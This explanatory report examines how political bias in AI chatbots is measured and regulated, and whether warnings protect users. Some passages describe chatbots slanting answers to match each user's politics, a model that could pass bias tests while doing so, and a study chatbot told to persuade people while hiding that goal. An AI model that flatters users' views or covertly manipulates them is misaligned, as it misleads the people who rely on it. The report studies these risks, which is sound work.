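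One of OpenAI's models then graded every answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. But the worst score OpenAI reports for those models is 0.138, so the improvement is at most about 0.04 points. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal wording affected their objectivity more than strongly conservative wording did.

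OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be 10%.

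Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of opposite requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

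| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly | Tested with standing instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four models about equal. GPT-5 might have done better with ChatGPT's standing instructions, since Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the score.

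Using a Claude model to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked the grades by having GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two models agreed on 92% of them. Human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they miss the same problems, and these two sometimes applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

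Anthropic's even-handedness scores have risen since then. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Later, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests to write funny stories with a political point or to convince the user of something.

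The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an automated news site, reports that Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for three newer models in October. The site tested two of these models on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. A model with a failure rate of about 8% could still pass all 36 pairs, so the test is too small to confirm the 99%.

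Anthropic uses two methods to make Claude more even-handed. In post-training, it rewards answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell whether Claude is liberal or conservative. It also puts rules about political balance in the chatbot's standing instructions. The Mythos 5.1 result suggests that a model can score very well on this test without the instructions. But in the study in which 10,007 Americans rated models' answers, telling the models to be more neutral reduced the slant readers perceived. The researchers think this happened because the models used more ambivalent words, which doesn't necessarily mean they covered both sides better.

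### What the developers' tests miss

Anthropic's main measure of even-handedness can detect a uniform slant but would mostly miss one that matches each user's views. A chatbot that agreed with everyone could get a perfect score by writing equally good essays for a user who wanted a case for the Democrats' health policy and a user who wanted a case for the Republicans'. The company also counts how often a model acknowledges opposing views, which should reveal some of this agreement. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, the highest rates among the six models.

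OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring a user-matched slant, because charged wording reveals the user's politics and the grader penalises answers that amplify those politics. But Timoneda points out that both companies vary the prompt but keep the user the same, and score only one answer to one message. The tests don't cover what happens after a user has explained their views over several messages, or when the chatbot remembers those views from an earlier conversation. A model could pass both tests and still take a position on abortion more often with strong conservatives than with anyone else, as Claude did in Timoneda's audit.

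Companies could address this by sending the same paired requests from accounts with different political histories. They could also use Timoneda's scripted conversations, which are designed for any developer to run on its own systems. This would multiply the number of answers to grade, but AI can grade them fairly cheaply.

Neither company's test makes the model choose between candidates. Convovo's test did, and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always preferred Democrats. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search. These may be a large share of the election answers people get, since Anthropic found that its models searched the web for more than 90% of test questions about the midterms.

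An outside test gave much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This doesn't contradict the developers' scores, because an answer could fail for reasons unrelated to slant, such as the factual errors found in nearly 36% of the election answers.

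Factual errors about voting are easier to fix than slant because they can be checked against an official answer. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company built information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, into ChatGPT before the midterms. Anthropic planned to show Claude users a banner linking to the same organisation's voter guide. Both measures should help someone who needs a registration deadline, but they won't change how a chatbot describes the candidates.

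### What would a neutral answer be?

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "Should my city introduce rent control?" Refusing to discuss it would avoid pushing the tenant either way, but would also withhold evidence that might help them decide. Refusing is neutral only if the chatbot does it consistently. If it won't discuss rent control but will explain the case for tax cuts, its refusal favours one side.

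The model could instead present both sides, giving equal space to the security that rent control offers existing tenants and the fear that landlords will build less. This seems fair to people who disagree, but it could leave the tenant thinking that economists are evenly split. According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), belief in the benefits of rent control conflicts with the consensus of academic economists.

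Following that consensus would mean telling the tenant that rent control probably won't do what its supporters hope. But experts can't settle how much a city should care about current tenants compared with people who want to move there, because that is a question of values, as in the death penalty debate.

Treating mirrored requests alike applies when one user asks for the best argument for rent control and another asks for the best argument against it. But if the evidence is stronger on one side, a chatbot can make the two arguments equally convincing only by overstating the weaker one or understating the stronger one. The approach also doesn't help with the tenant's question, because the tenant hasn't asked for either side's case.

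A chatbot therefore can't satisfy all four ideas of neutrality at once. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate about everything and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which seems the most sensible combination. For the tenant, that would mean reporting what economists think rent control does and then explaining the disagreement about whose interests matter most. But someone still has to decide whether a consensus exists, and people often disagree about that on politically charged questions.

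Jillian Fisher and colleagues make a more general version of this argument in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). They argue that complete neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what counts as neutral, and because training text, design choices and users all introduce bias. But following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can approximate it, for example by refusing some questions, presenting several reasonable views or disclosing a slant. They also consider neutrality across all available models, where different leanings might balance out. This would work badly if people chose the model that agreed with them, though there is little sign of that so far.

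### What governments require

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. The order doesn't cover the models companies offer the public. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply. In December, Reuters reported that the government would require companies to measure political bias in the models they sell to it.

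Supporters of the order can point to the many tests in which models lean left and reasonably argue that taxpayers of all parties shouldn't have to pay for a slanted product. The strongest objection is that the order names only ideas associated with the left, so its definition of neutrality looks partisan. The order also lets the government of the day judge which answers are biased. Since companies may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers, a rule about government purchases could change the answers that everyone gets.

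Requiring companies to measure bias is less intrusive than telling them what their models should say. But who chooses the test matters a lot, because a company free to choose would probably pick one on which it does well. OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own test and used their own models as the main graders.

The order may have encouraged companies to publish their results. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as highlighting its neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But the order can't be the only reason, because Anthropic had been reporting political bias assessments for its new models since February 2025, five months before the order.

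European rules mainly require disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. A separate regulation requires political advertisers to label their advertisements and name the sponsor, but it doesn't cover chatbots, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). Neither rule requires a chatbot's answers about an election to be balanced.

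### Do disclosures and warnings protect people?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the approach behind Article 50 in the week before the article took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and told everyone that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent label about AI-generated content, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for and an order to hide that goal.

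| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, already knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Showing people the instructions roughly halved the effect. These participants argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, thought less of the campaign's methods and supported harsher penalties for the campaign. Campaigns therefore have a reason to avoid such a disclosure unless the law requires it.

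The experiment may understate how much disclosure protects people, because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. In real life, someone who saw the disclosed instructions might close the window. But people could learn to ignore a notice they see every day. A dishonest campaign could also publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to auditing.

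Disclosing intent can't do much about the slant that most models already have, because that slant usually doesn't come from an instruction to persuade, so the company has no such instruction to disclose. General advice about AI could cover these cases as well, and it doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning, a few sentences long, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The two experiments had 3,208 American participants. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and in the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions.

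The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Telling people which side the model would argue for didn't help significantly more than the general warning alone. The model nearly always argued against people's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the change without a warning therefore wasn't persuasion, and the warnings may have prevented more than 48% of the change that was. The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

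Together, the two studies suggest that people become more resistant when they learn that a chatbot may be trying to influence them, not just that it is a chatbot. The warnings in the autocomplete experiments did not make people more resistant.

### Warnings also weaken accurate corrections

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when people distrust a chatbot that is trying to correct a mistaken belief. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

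Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other party's side. A stronger version of the warning added a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party. Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw him with Donald Trump. The two parties' supporters therefore received opposite warnings, which can't both have been accurate.

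Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

People stayed interested in the conversation after the stronger warning. They wrote and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side. The warning also made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and slightly reduced their trust in chatbots generally. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust after their warning, perhaps because it didn't accuse the AI of favouring the other party. But they tested this warning only on contested political issues, so it might also make people resist accurate corrections.

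Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose nine in ten political conversations move someone towards a more accurate view and one in ten moves someone equally far in the wrong direction. If each shift counts as one unit, ten conversations produce a net gain of eight. A warning that halves every effect reduces that gain to four, even though it also halves the harm from the misleading conversation, as intended. The same warning would help if the chatbot misled people more often than it informed them.

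Warnings may also affect one party more than the other. Among participants who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. If politicians on only one side keep attacking chatbots, their supporters may be better protected from slanted answers but also learn less from accurate ones. That could widen the gap between the parties on factual questions, even if chatbots give everyone the same answers.

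A better warning would make people more resistant to misleading answers than to accurate ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning before two conversations, one with a chatbot that corrects a mistake and one with a chatbot that spreads it. If the warning reduced both chatbots' influence equally, it would only have made people harder to persuade.
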